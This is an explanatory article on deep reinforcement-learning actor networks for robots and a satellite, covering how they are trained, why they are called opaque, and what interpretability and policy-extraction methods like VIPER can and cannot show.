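# Opacity and unsafe sensitivity of deep reinforcement-learning controllers

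## How an actor network controls a machine

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A designer writes down a numerical score for good behaviour, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to raise the score. When the controller is a neural network with several layers, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. Engineers have used it on walking robots, on simulated drones and rockets, and since 2025 on a satellite in orbit. The part that runs on the machine is usually an actor network, also called a policy network, which is a neural network that turns a list of measurements into motor commands. On a legged robot, it does this many times a second.

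### One robot, step by step

ANYmal is a four-legged robot with three motorised joints in each leg. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a simple "blind" walking controller for it, which uses neither a camera nor a laser scanner. At each step, the actor network receives 48 numbers. Three give the velocity the user commands, three give the direction of gravity relative to the body, and six give the body's linear and angular velocity. The other 36 are the positions of the twelve joints, their velocities and their targets from the previous step. The network returns twelve new joint targets. A conventional proportional-derivative (PD) controller at each joint then applies a torque that grows with the joint's distance from its target, minus a damping term that grows with the joint's speed. The legs move, the network receives 48 updated numbers, and the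 cycle repeats.

In standard terminology, the *state* is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings, including things no sensor reports, such as how slippery the floor is. The *observation* is the list of 48 numbers, and the *action* is the list of twelve joint targets. The actor network computes the *policy*, the rule that determines the action from the observation.

Textbooks often treat the state and the observation as the same thing. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that a controller may need the whole history of observations to recover the state, but assume that the current observation is enough in their test problems. On hardware, the two differ. Shi and colleagues treat ANYmal's joint sensors as practically exact, but report significant errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation. Zhang,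 Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, explain that the actor then computes its action from the wrong observation, while the world changes according to the true state. They give the example of a car with a faulty GPS position, which hits a wall because it steers a route that would be fine only from where the GPS places it.

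The controller and the machine form a *closed loop*. Each action helps determine the next state, which determines the next observation, which in turn determines the next action. An error in a single measurement can therefore die out or grow over the following steps, depending as much on the robot's mechanics as on the network.

That leaves the *reward*, the score that the designer attaches to each step. The documentation for the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a standard test problem, gives a complete example. A simulated two-legged figure must walk forward as fast as it can without falling, and the program picks 17 joint torques every 0.015 seconds. For each such step, the figure earns 5 points if its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques and a small penalty for hard contacts.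 Staying upright therefore earns as much as walking at 4 metres per second, while full torque at all 17 joints loses only about 0.27 points. The reward doesn't describe a gait, so the learning algorithm has to find one, and any gait that scores well counts as good control by this measure.

### Training an actor with a critic

The algorithms behind most of these controllers are *model-free*, meaning that they learn only from recorded experience and build no estimate of how the machine responds to an action. *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Boston Dynamics' account of its four-legged robot Spot, describes the method engineers have long used instead, model predictive control, which uses a model of the robot to predict its future states and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. The name "model-free" is slightly misleading, since most training takes place inside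 a physics simulator, which is itself a very detailed model. But the learning algorithm uses the simulator only to generate experience, and the finished actor contains no identifiable equation of motion. Anyone who wants to prove something about the robot's movements has to bring those equations back in.

The controller gains experience one step at a time, but the designer cares about long-run performance, so training maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. A second network, the *critic*, estimates this return. Its output Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on.

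Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm that Lillicrap and colleagues introduced, trains the two networks side by side. The actor, written μ(s), proposes an action, and the program adds random noise to it so that training also covers actions the actor would not have proposed. The program stores what happened: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It then draws a random batch from this store and computes for each item a target

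y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)),

which is the reward actually received plus the discounted estimate of everything after it. The critic's weights move so as to shrink the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. (The primes on Q′ and μ′ mark slowly trailing copies of the two networks; without them, learning went badly in many of the test problems.) Then comes the actor's turn. The algorithm works out in which direction a slight change of action would raise the critic's estimate, and shifts the actor's weights so that its output moves that way. In symbols, the update follows the average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s), where the first gradient is with respect to the action and the second with respect to the actor's weights.

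After training, only the actor runs on the machine. The critic and the noise are no longer needed, but the actor's quality still depends on how good the critic was. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that DDPG's critic tends to overestimate returns. They also showed that this error can compound, because the actor drifts towards an overrated action and the critic then uses that action to compute its next targets.

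DDPG's actor is deterministic, so the same observation always yields the same action. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations*, a paper from October 2026, still presents DDPG as a practical choice for continuous actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed TD3 as a repair. It keeps the deterministic actor but trains two critics, uses the smaller of their estimates, and updates the actor less often.

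*Stochastic* actors output a probability distribution, from which the program draws the action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), described by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains such an actor in cautious steps by removing the incentive to change the probability of any sampled action by more than about 20 per cent in one round of updates. Soft actor-critic (SAC), described by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, which keeps the actor exploring. Whether an actor is stochastic matters less in operation than in training. Haarnoja and colleagues used the mean of the distribution when they evaluated their policies, and generally got higher returns that way. An actor used like this is an ordinary function that maps each observation to one action.

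A simulator never matches the machine exactly. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), who built a learned controller for a small satellite, note in *LeLaR* that neural networks tend to do well between the cases they trained on and badly beyond them. Developers usually address this with *domain randomization*, in which the training program randomly varies the physics, sensor noise and disturbances in the hope that the real machine falls within that range. Boston Dynamics varied stair dimensions, terrain roughness and ground friction across more than a million simulations. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory that works with the company, also varied robot masses and the constants that relate motor current to torque. For the satellite, Djebko and colleagues varied the moments of inertia by up to 15 per cent on each axis, and the controller then worked in orbit without further training there.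 But random variation mostly produces ordinary difficulties, and Shi and colleagues found that walking policies trained this way still had weaknesses that are hard to find with random noise.

### The network as a formula

Most of the analysis of actor networks concerns one type, the ReLU network. ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, and it is the function ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A network with two hidden layers computes

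h1 = ReLU(W1 x + b1)
h2 = ReLU(W2 h1 + b2)
a = W3 h2 + b3

Here x is the observation, a is the action, the W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of constants, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Training sets only the weights and constants. Since each unit either passes its input through or outputs zero, the network computes a single affine formula (a weighted sum plus a constant) on each of many patches of the input space, called linear regions. Some actors use smooth functions instead of ReLU. The example policy of Schulman and colleagues has two hidden layers of 64 units that use the S-shaped function tanh.

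A very small ReLU network is useful for fixing ideas. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units. Let

z = 10(x1 − x2),

let the hidden units compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(z − 1), and let the action be

a = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

If z is negative, both units output zero and a = 0. If z is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, so a = z. If z is above 1, both outputs increase at the same rate, so their difference stays fixed and a = 1. For example, x1 could be the speed a driver has requested and x2 the measured speed, both in metres per second, with a as the throttle position, from closed to fully open. The throttle is then closed when the speeds are equal, half open when the measured speed is 0.05 below the request, and fully open when it is 0.1 below.

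This network has nine weights and constants, several of them zero or repeated, and a reader can check its behaviour for every input in a minute. Real actors are too large to check this way. Even a modest network with the 48 inputs and 12 outputs of the blind ANYmal controller and two hidden layers of 64 units has 8,076 weights and constants.

Shi and colleagues also studied a more capable ANYmal controller that perceives the terrain and takes 341 numbers as input. These are the same 48 numbers plus 208 samples of ground height, 72 numbers of joint history and 13 that track the phase of the gait. The controller also has an internal memory, so the same 341 numbers can lead to different actions at different times. The simulated Humanoid has a similar number of inputs. Robustness researchers usually give it 376 state dimensions, the figure in an older version of the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*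 page. The current version lists 348, because the maintainers removed 28 entries that were always zero. Even 348 slightly overstates the size of the problem, because only 45 of the entries are positions and velocities of the joints and torso. The other 303 are masses, inertias, velocities and forces of the body parts, which the simulator calculates.

### Where such controllers run

The clearest commercial case is Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot that customers use for factory inspection, nuclear decommissioning and work in Arctic mines. In version 4.0, the company added a learned policy to Spot's walking software. The network took over the part of the problem that engineers found hard to program by hand, and a model-based controller still handles the rest. Boston Dynamics also trains its humanoid robot Atlas with reinforcement learning, according to Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how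 Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot* (2026), but this does not show that Atlas is working at customers' sites.

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched on 14 January 2025, was the first satellite to run under an AI-based attitude controller, according to the University of Würzburg. The actor, developed by Djebko and colleagues, takes 39 numbers, all scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and once a second returns torque commands for three reaction wheels (flywheels that turn the satellite as they speed up or slow down). The learned controller is experimental. A run could last 15 minutes at most, the satellite keeps a classical PD controller as its default, and a monitor called the Safety Cage turns the learned controller off if the telemetry leaves preset limits. A team also used ANYmal's terrain-perceiving controller in the field, during a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge,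 a robotics competition in tunnels and caves.

All of these machines keep some conventional engineering around the network, whether a joint controller beneath it, a model-based partner or an off switch. One reason for caution is the argument that nobody can certify a system containing an actor network, because these networks are opaque and sensitive. To certify a system is to supply a proof or a statistical bound that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. Actor networks are opaque in that people cannot tell by inspection what they will do. Boston Dynamics points out that a learned policy is no longer human-readable source code, and Shi and colleagues write of a "black box" whose failures are hard to predict. The networks are sensitive in that a small change in the observation can produce a very different action. Zhang and colleagues warn that a policy without robustness to sensor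 error can fail catastrophically.

Both premises have some support, but the inference from them to the conclusion is much weaker. The throttle network above is as readable as a controller can be, yet it still goes from closed to fully open on a difference of 0.1 metres per second, so a controller can be highly sensitive without being opaque. Whether that sensitivity is dangerous depends on the car, and neither premise is about the car.

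## What it means to call an actor network opaque

An engineer who has trained an actor network can print every number in it. For the 48-input network described above, there are 8,076 numbers, which together with three lines of arithmetic determine the action for every possible observation. Yet the engineer cannot tell by reading them whether the robot will lift its left front foot when its body tips forward. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) accepts that a trained network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but also that its formula generally has no intelligible reading in terms of the thing it is about. So "opaque" cannot simply mean "unknown", and people use the word for at least three different complaints: secrecy, size and missing reasons.

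### Secrecy, size and missing reasons

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. A manufacturer may keep the weights to itself, leaving customers and inspectors nothing to examine. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises an older list of sources of opacity that includes corporate and state secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity. Disclosing the weights solves the problem of secrecy, at least for an inspector who can read code, but it doesn't help an engineer who already has them. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) makes a similar point using the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. Developers typically have the learned parameters, but for many people the parameters are not the relevant thing to know.

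The complaint about size is that a person cannot work through the calculation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls the missing property *simulatability*: a person can take the input and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, go through every step to the output. Computing one action with the modest network takes 7,936 multiplications. At ten seconds each, that is about 22 hours of nonstop work for a single set of joint targets. The obstacle is the amount of arithmetic, not the fact that the robot's computer does it in a fraction of a second. As Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for a human to follow, but anyone can check it afterwards.

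Someone who spent the 22 hours would have twelve joint targets but still not know why the leg should move that way. This is the complaint about missing reasons. Creel observes that a system can contain all the information that produces its output without containing it as reasons a human could understand. With model predictive control, an engineer can look up the predicted movement after a fall and see where the prediction went wrong, but an actor's calculation contains no predicted state. The critic's estimate of the return can't replace one because it is a single number and isn't available on the machine.

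Researchers can add the prediction back. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) explains an action by the chain of events that the learning program predicted would follow, with a mathematical guarantee that this chain is consistent with the program's Q-values. The paper's blackjack example shows the final outcomes that a well-trained and a badly trained player predict if they take another card. These predictions help with debugging, but they reflect what the program learned in training and may differ from what happens in a game.

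Creel separates knowledge of the rule a system follows, knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, and knowledge of one particular run on particular data and hardware. An engineer can get the third kind for an actor network by logging every intermediate number. The rule is harder to find, if a rule means something shorter and more general than the network's 8,076 numbers.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes the opacity of a finished network's predictions from *learning opacity*, our poor understanding of how the weights evolve during training. It attributes learning opacity partly to the sensitivity of the training process, in which small differences in the initial weights can lead to very different results. This is different from a finished actor's sensitivity to its observation. A certifier can mostly ignore learning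 opacity, since the weights no longer change once the network is on the robot. It matters again if the manufacturer retrains, because a second network trained in the same way may behave differently and needs its own examination.

### Unpredictable and unproved are different complaints

An opaque actor can still be predictable one observation at a time. If it is deterministic, anyone with a copy can feed it the 48 numbers and get exactly the action the robot would take. But people can't predict its actions without running it, or for all observations at once. A person can also understand a system completely and still not be able to predict it. Stein and Raidl mention a ball placed on the peak of a gable roof. The ball obeys simple laws, but which way it rolls depends on an offset that may be too small for anyone to measure.

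A proof also doesn't require that anyone can read the network. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) considers ReLU networks that imitate a model predictive controller. Designers use these networks because they need less computation than the original controller. Beforehand, a computer uses the network's weights to solve two optimisation problems, whose solutions measure how far the network departs from the original. If the error is small enough, the closed loop is stable. The conditions are only sufficient, so a network that fails them may still be stable. Conversely, the throttle network is readable, but proving anything about the car's speed also requires equations for the car.

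### Linear regions and activation patterns

The size complaint needs a closer look, because a ReLU network has much more structure than a list of weights suggests. Take one observation x. Write 1 for each hidden unit that is on (passing its input through) and 0 for each that is off, and the resulting string of digits is the *activation pattern* for x. Now put the first layer's digits on the diagonal of a matrix D1, with zeros everywhere else, and the second layer's digits on the diagonal of D2. For this x, multiplying by D1 and D2 has the same effect as applying ReLU, so the network computes

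h1 = D1(W1 x + b1)
h2 = D2(W2 h1 + b2)
a = W3 h2 + b3

Substituting each line into the next gives

a = A x + c,

where A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1
and c = W3 D2 (W2 D1 b1 + b2) + b3.

Observations with the same pattern have the same D1 and D2, and therefore the same A and c. All the observations that share a pattern make up one linear region, and within it the network is equivalent to a table of coefficients, A, and a list of constants, c. For the modest network, A and c have 12 × 48 + 12 = 588 entries.

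The regions have flat sides. A unit in the first layer switches on or off where its weighted sum equals zero, which is a flat surface through the space of observations. Units in the second layer divide each of the resulting pieces in the same way. *AffineLens* (2026), which presents a tool for listing regions, describes the result as a finite collection of convex regions with one affine function on each. The function's coefficients change at a boundary, but the action doesn't jump, because the output of the unit that switches there approaches zero from both sides.

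The throttle network has two hidden units, so four patterns are conceivable. The second unit is on only when z is above 1, and then the first is on as well, so the pattern 01 never occurs. That leaves three regions:

| Activation pattern | Measured speed x2, compared with requested speed x1 | Throttle |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | equal or higher | a = 0 |
| 10 | lower by up to 0.1 m/s | a = 10x1 − 10x2 |
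| 11 | lower by more than 0.1 m/s | a = z − (z − 1) = 1 |

This table is the whole policy and is easier to read than the nine weights and constants it came from. The modest network also has such a table in principle, but its patterns have 128 digits, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) conceivable patterns. Many correspond to no observation, and a robot would probably visit only a tiny fraction of the rest.

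The number of weights is a poor guide to the length of this table. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) compares a ReLU controller with 500 hidden units to a controller with two gains, on a system whose state is a single number. A ReLU network with one input and no bias terms has at most two slopes, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, however many units it has.

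### Counting the regions a robot passes through

A realistic actor has too many regions to list, so in practice researchers count those along a path. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) made the first detailed count of this kind for learned policies in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They join successive observations with straight segments and calculate where each unit switches on or off. Along a segment, a first-layer unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. Each crossing divides the segment, and they then repeat the calculation for the next layer on each piece.

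For the throttle network, suppose the driver has requested 20 metres per second and the measured speed rises from 19.8 to 20.1 in one step. Then z falls from 2 to −1. The second unit switches off at 19.9 and the first at 20, so the segment has two transitions and visits three regions. The method counts the middle region even though the car's computer evaluates the network only at the two ends. To compare networks of different sizes, Cohan and colleagues divide the number of transitions by the number of hidden units and by the length of the path.

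They trained policies with PPO on four simulated locomotion tasks: HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional, two-legged runner with 17 observation values), Walker, Ant and Swimmer. They used 18 network sizes, from 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, with five random seeds for each, and trained for two million steps. They then fixed a path produced by the finished policy and counted the region boundaries along it at each stage of training.

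On HalfCheetah the count rose gradually, by about 50 per cent. The number of transitions was roughly proportional to the number of hidden units. When divided by the number of hidden units, the densities for all network sizes agreed to within about 30 per cent, with slightly denser regions in deeper networks. Paths generated by random actions had densities in the same range as the finished policy's path. The density along the robot's actual path at each stage fell over training, because the paths grew longer as the robot learned to run.

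A rise of 50 per cent means that the untrained network already had two thirds as many transitions as the trained one. Yet the untrained network is easy to describe, because Cohan and colleagues started the output layer with weights scaled down to 0.01, which keeps the actor's initial output close to zero for any ordinary observation. Training mainly changed the coefficients in the regions between the boundaries. Finer regions allow finer control, so training could plausibly make a network opaque by dividing the space more and more finely where the robot spends its time, but these results fit that explanation poorly.

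The result is fairly well supported within its range. SAC gave very different densities early in training but a similar pattern later, and LunarLander, a landing task without a repeating gait, also showed a gradual increase under PPO. Networks that Cohan and colleagues trained to copy the finished policies had far fewer transitions and no general increase, although they also started from different initial weights. The main weakness is that the study reports only average densities along a path, which could hide a short stretch of very fine regions, such as when a foot hits the ground. Counting boundaries also doesn't measure how much the coefficients change at each one.

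Trained policies are still complicated. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, report that even a small neural policy used around 950 different linear formulas in a run of 1,000 steps. Understanding one formula perfectly would therefore usually explain only one step. The large number of formulas makes the policy hard to understand, but most of that number comes from the architecture and the random initial weights.

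Opacity also seems largely unnecessary for good control. Wabartha and Pineau built an actor limited to 8 or 64 linear formulas and trained it with SAC on a set of simulated robots. Its average score was 0.81 with 8 formulas and 0.85 with 64, against 0.87 for the ordinary SAC actor. A person can print the eight formulas and see which one was in use at any moment. However, a separate network with three layers of 1,024 units selects the formula, and its selections are as hard to explain as the outputs of other deep networks.

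Later region counts come mostly from outside reinforcement learning, and they do not support using the number of regions to measure how hard a network is to read. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) finds that trained networks use fewer regions as their tasks become more complex. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) develops a theory of how densely regions lie near the training data and how this relates to robustness. Actors that use a smooth activation such as tanh instead of ReLU have no linear regions, yet they are no easier to read.

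### Three hard cases

A controller can be called opaque to a person, for a given question, if the person has all its numbers and still can't answer the question in a reasonable time by inspecting them. This definition should also give sensible results for controllers that are not neural networks.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained very large linear policies for the simulated Humanoid, which multiply the rescaled observation by a single matrix. The best earned average rewards of over 11,500, compared with about 5,000 for standing still for a whole run. For the older Humanoid, with 376 inputs and 17 torques, the matrix has 6,392 coefficients. The policy has exactly one linear region, but working out one action by hand would take nearly as long as for the modest ReLU network. Lipton had already argued that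 a linear model with enough dimensions can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

This linear policy is transparent for local questions, such as how one input affects one torque, but opaque for the question of how the robot will walk. The effect of one input on one torque is a single coefficient that is the same in every state, which is not true of a ReLU network. Even so, the coefficient is less informative than it looks. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can be fragile, since they depend on which other inputs the designer included. Most of the Humanoid's inputs depend on its posture and motion, so a knee can't bend while all the other inputs stay fixed. Across a hundred random seeds, Mania and colleagues found policies that hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl, and one has to simulate the body to find out which of these a given matrix produces.

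A deep decision tree can be transparent in one use and opaque in another. Suppose a controller applies 20 yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether the body tilts by more than 3 degrees, and each sequence of answers leads to its own action. An engineer can follow the 20 comparisons behind one action in a minute, but the whole tree may have 2²⁰ endpoints, just over a million, which is too many for anyone to examine. Lipton notes this gap between the size of a tree and the length of one path through it, and suggests that simulatability may therefore come in two kinds. The tree is transparent to an investigator tracing one path after an accident, but opaque to a certifier who wants to know whether any endpoint is dangerous, although a computer could check every endpoint.

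A ReLU actor computes the same general kind of function as a gain-scheduled controller, which engineers have long accepted. In gain scheduling, a standard technique in classical control, an engineer designs a separate linear controller for each of several operating conditions, such as an aircraft flying at different speeds and altitudes, and the machine switches between them as a measured quantity changes. Cohan and colleagues remark that control engineers commonly design piecewise-affine strategies in this way. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) turns trained policies into short tables of local linear rules that look much like gain schedules, though such a table describes an imitation of the network.

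The similarity extends to some optimisation-based controllers. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) describes a controller that solves a small optimisation problem at every step and represents the same class of functions as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. It learned to swing a hanging pole upright on a moving cart. Unlike model predictive control, this version uses no predictive model, so an engineer who inspects the optimisation problem won't find a forecast of the pole's motion.

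A gain schedule is easier to read than an actor network for two reasons. First, it has few entries, whereas the small policy that Wabartha and Pineau examined needed a new formula at almost every step. Second, its boundaries have meaning. The engineer chose to change gains at a certain airspeed and can say what model of the aircraft each set of gains was for. A boundary in an actor network is defined by a weighted sum of dozens of measurements, with weights produced by training. The second advantage depends partly on documentation. If a company lost the design notes and labels, the aircraft would fly as before, but a new engineer would have a table of numbers without the reasons for them. Even with perfect notes, the schedule would not be a proof of safety, because a controller that is stable at each of two airspeeds can still misbehave while the aircraft accelerates from one to the other.

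## What inspection methods can and cannot show

A table of linear regions explains the throttle network completely, but nobody can write one out for a walking robot's network. For larger actors, engineers can examine the trained network, fit a simpler, readable policy to its behaviour, or train a readable policy from the start instead of a network.

### Which inputs mattered

Input attribution gives each measurement a score for its influence on one action. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the action changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. For a ReLU network, the gradients at an observation are the entries of the coefficient table A for the linear region containing that observation, so a computer can calculate them exactly and quickly.

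Gradients can be misleading in the throttle network. Suppose the driver has requested 20 metres per second. At a measured speed of 19.95, the throttle is half open and its gradient with respect to measured speed is −10. At 19.8, the throttle is fully open and its gradients with respect to measured and requested speed are both zero. Taken literally, this means that neither speed matters at that point, but the throttle is open only because the car is slower than requested.

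The Integrated Gradients method avoids this by comparing the observation with a reference observation. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by the change in each input, so that the scores add up to the change in the action. If the reference is a car already moving at the requested 20 metres per second, the measured speed gets a score of 1 and the requested speed gets 0, which is sensible. If the reference is a parked car with no speed requested, the requested speed gets 100 and the measured speed gets −99. Both pairs correctly add up to 1, but the scores depend on which reference the engineer chooses, and for a robot with 48 inputs there is often no obvious choice.

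Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, accept that attribution can show which inputs contributed at a single time step. They object that walking is a sequence of movements, in which the purpose of a torque depends on what the legs have just done and are about to do.

### Sorting a gait into phases

Their alternative is to divide a gait into phases and explain each phase separately. They trained a TD3 actor with two hidden layers of 256 units on HalfCheetah, where it earned about 9,668 per run, and recorded five runs of 1,000 steps. A program called UMAP placed the recorded states on a flat map with similar states close together, and a clustering routine divided the map into K groups. They tried every K from 2 to 20 and kept the one with the lowest conditional entropy,

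H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is the share of steps in group i and pᵢⱼ is the share of those steps whose successor lies in group j. H is low when the current group predicts the next one. The lowest value came at K = 10. Of the 251 steps in group 7, for example, 250 led to group 8, so the inner sum for that group has a size of only about 0.03. For group 5 it is about 0.87, because 276 of its 546 steps led to group 0 and 244 to group 6.

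The groups match recognisable postures. The runner is in the air in phase 0, lands on its front leg in phase 1, leans back in phase 4 and leaves the ground in phase 5. About half the time it then returns to phase 0. Otherwise it first goes through four more phases, in which it lands on its rear leg or both legs and jumps again.

Yasui and colleagues then fitted a separate model to the actions in each phase. It has the form

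action = b + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f₁₇(s₁₇),

in which each f is a curve that a person can plot. In the air, the height of the torso had one of the strongest influences on the torques. In phase 5, the rate at which the body was pitching had a much stronger influence when the long cycle followed than when the short one did. An average over whole runs would probably have hidden this, since the pitch rate matters much less in other phases.

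These curves fit the network better in some phases than in others. R², the share of the variation in the actions that a model reproduces, was 0.90 in phase 5 but only 0.61 in phase 1, when the front leg hits the ground. Yasui and colleagues argue that an explanation can identify the important inputs without reproducing every torque. That is reasonable for someone who wants a general idea of the gait, but a safety investigator would care a great deal about the 39 per cent of the variation that the curves miss in phase 1.

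The claim that the actor has learned phases internally is harder to support. A running body has phases whatever controls it, because a foot must leave the ground before it can land again. The clusters contain states that the network and the body produced together, and the method does not examine the network's hidden units. The explanation of the branch has a similar weakness, because the pitch rate affects the next phase through mechanics as well as through the actor. A body that rotates faster lands in a different posture. A more direct test would be to give the actor a false pitch rate, leave the simulated body unchanged, and check whether the other cycle followed.

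The method also did not transfer well. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, report that it failed to find consistent phases for Ant and Walker2D. One possible reason they give connects opacity with sensitivity: if a small difference in state leads to a large difference in action, two steps with nearly the same posture can belong to different parts of the gait. They therefore clustered each step by its state, its action, the next state and the next action. They also replaced the entropy, which a few very long phases can make artificially low, with the score

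C = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) maxⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the share of steps in phase i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from phase i to phase j in one step.

Averaged over ten random seeds, C rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant and from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah, but only from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D. The formula severely penalises slow phases, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the method failed. A perfectly regular gait in which each phase lasts ten steps would have Pᵢᵢ = 0.9 and a score of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. HalfCheetah scores well partly because each of its phases lasts about one step, so dividing its movement into phases simplifies it less than the word "phase" suggests. The follow-up presents clearer pictures of the movement but leaves explaining the decisions within each phase to future work.

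### Changing units inside the network

Researchers get stronger evidence about what a network's internal units do when they change those units and observe the effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this with large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In certain layers of these networks, each unit adds a fixed vector to the calculation, multiplied by how active the unit is. The researchers identified the words that each vector made most likely, selected groups of units associated with "fast" or "slow", and held their activity at a chosen value. Across ten simulated tasks, the robot's hand moved about 28 per cent further on average when they did this to the "fast" groups than to the "slow" groups.

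This is causal evidence, which the phase study lacks. However, the technique depends on a vocabulary the network learned from language training before it controlled a robot, so a small walking actor has no words to attach to its units. An average change in speed is also of little use for predicting what the arm will do in one particular position.

Removing most of a small network's connections can make it easier to inspect. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reduced a network for the video game Pong to 37 parameters while keeping its average score at 21, the maximum. The study also used the reduced network to expose a known flaw in learned Pong policies, which arises because the computer opponent always follows the ball. However, the Pong network had only six inputs, and a legged robot needs many more.

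### Fitting a tree to the actor

A surrogate policy imitates the actor in a form that people can read. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. This method, which remains a common point of comparison, fits a decision tree to the actions of a trained network. In the first round, the network controls the system while the program records each state and the network's action, then fits a tree to these records. In each later round, the latest tree takes control, but the program still records what the network would have done in each state. It adds these records to the old ones and fits a new tree. At the end it keeps the tree that performed best.

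The tree has to take control because its mistakes lead to states that the expert would never have reached. If the records came only from the expert's runs, the tree would have no examples of how to recover. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) confirmed on classic control problems and simulated robots that imitators trained on states they reached themselves did better than imitators trained only on the expert's.

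VIPER's own addition to this older loop, which is called DAgger, is a weight for each state,

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the expert expects from state s and the second term is the expected return after the worst available action. When a pole is almost upright, one wrong push costs little and the weight is small. When the pole is about to fall, a wrong push may forfeit the rest of the run, so the program samples that state more often.

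Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to obtain a perfect Pong score with a tree of 769 nodes, where DAgger needed 7,967. Later results are less favourable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no difference on average between same-sized trees from the two methods on the original Atari version of Pong. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but still not the best available compromise between size and performance. VIPER's weight is also hard to compute for robots, because the calculation requires finding the worst action in a list, and torques vary continuously. Kohler and colleagues left the weight out of their experiments on simulated robots.

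### Why high agreement can hide a failure

Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate matches the actor. When the actor chooses from a short list of actions, researchers usually measure how often the surrogate makes the same choice. When it outputs torques, they use the average error or R². They may also compare returns. All of these are averages, and an average can be excellent even if the surrogate is wrong in the few states that matter. At 50 decisions a second, a surrogate that agrees with the actor 99.9 per cent of the time still differs from it about 180 times an hour. These differences may all be harmless, but one could also occur just as the robot starts to fall.

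Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that an imitator can match an expert's actions closely and still perform badly. A walker starts in the middle and has 300 steps. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of 300, and the right end has a prize between 299 and 300. The expert walks left and goes through the door. An imitator that always walks left matches the expert on every step but one, but it misses the door and earns nothing. An imitator that always walks right earns over 299, even though it disagrees with the expert almost everywhere.

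VIPER's weight would make the step at the door count for more in training. But the weight relies on estimates of the return, which can be wrong, and it can only emphasise states that appear in the records. In a simplified Pong game, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that averaged a perfect score over 50 games. An automatic solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The surrogate had introduced this fault, which the original network did not have, so an inspector could easily have blamed the network for it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree and proved that it never loses, but the proof does not cover the network.

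Equal returns also do not show that the controllers are stable. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the tree and the network both earned the maximum score, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of bringing the system back to its target. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height.

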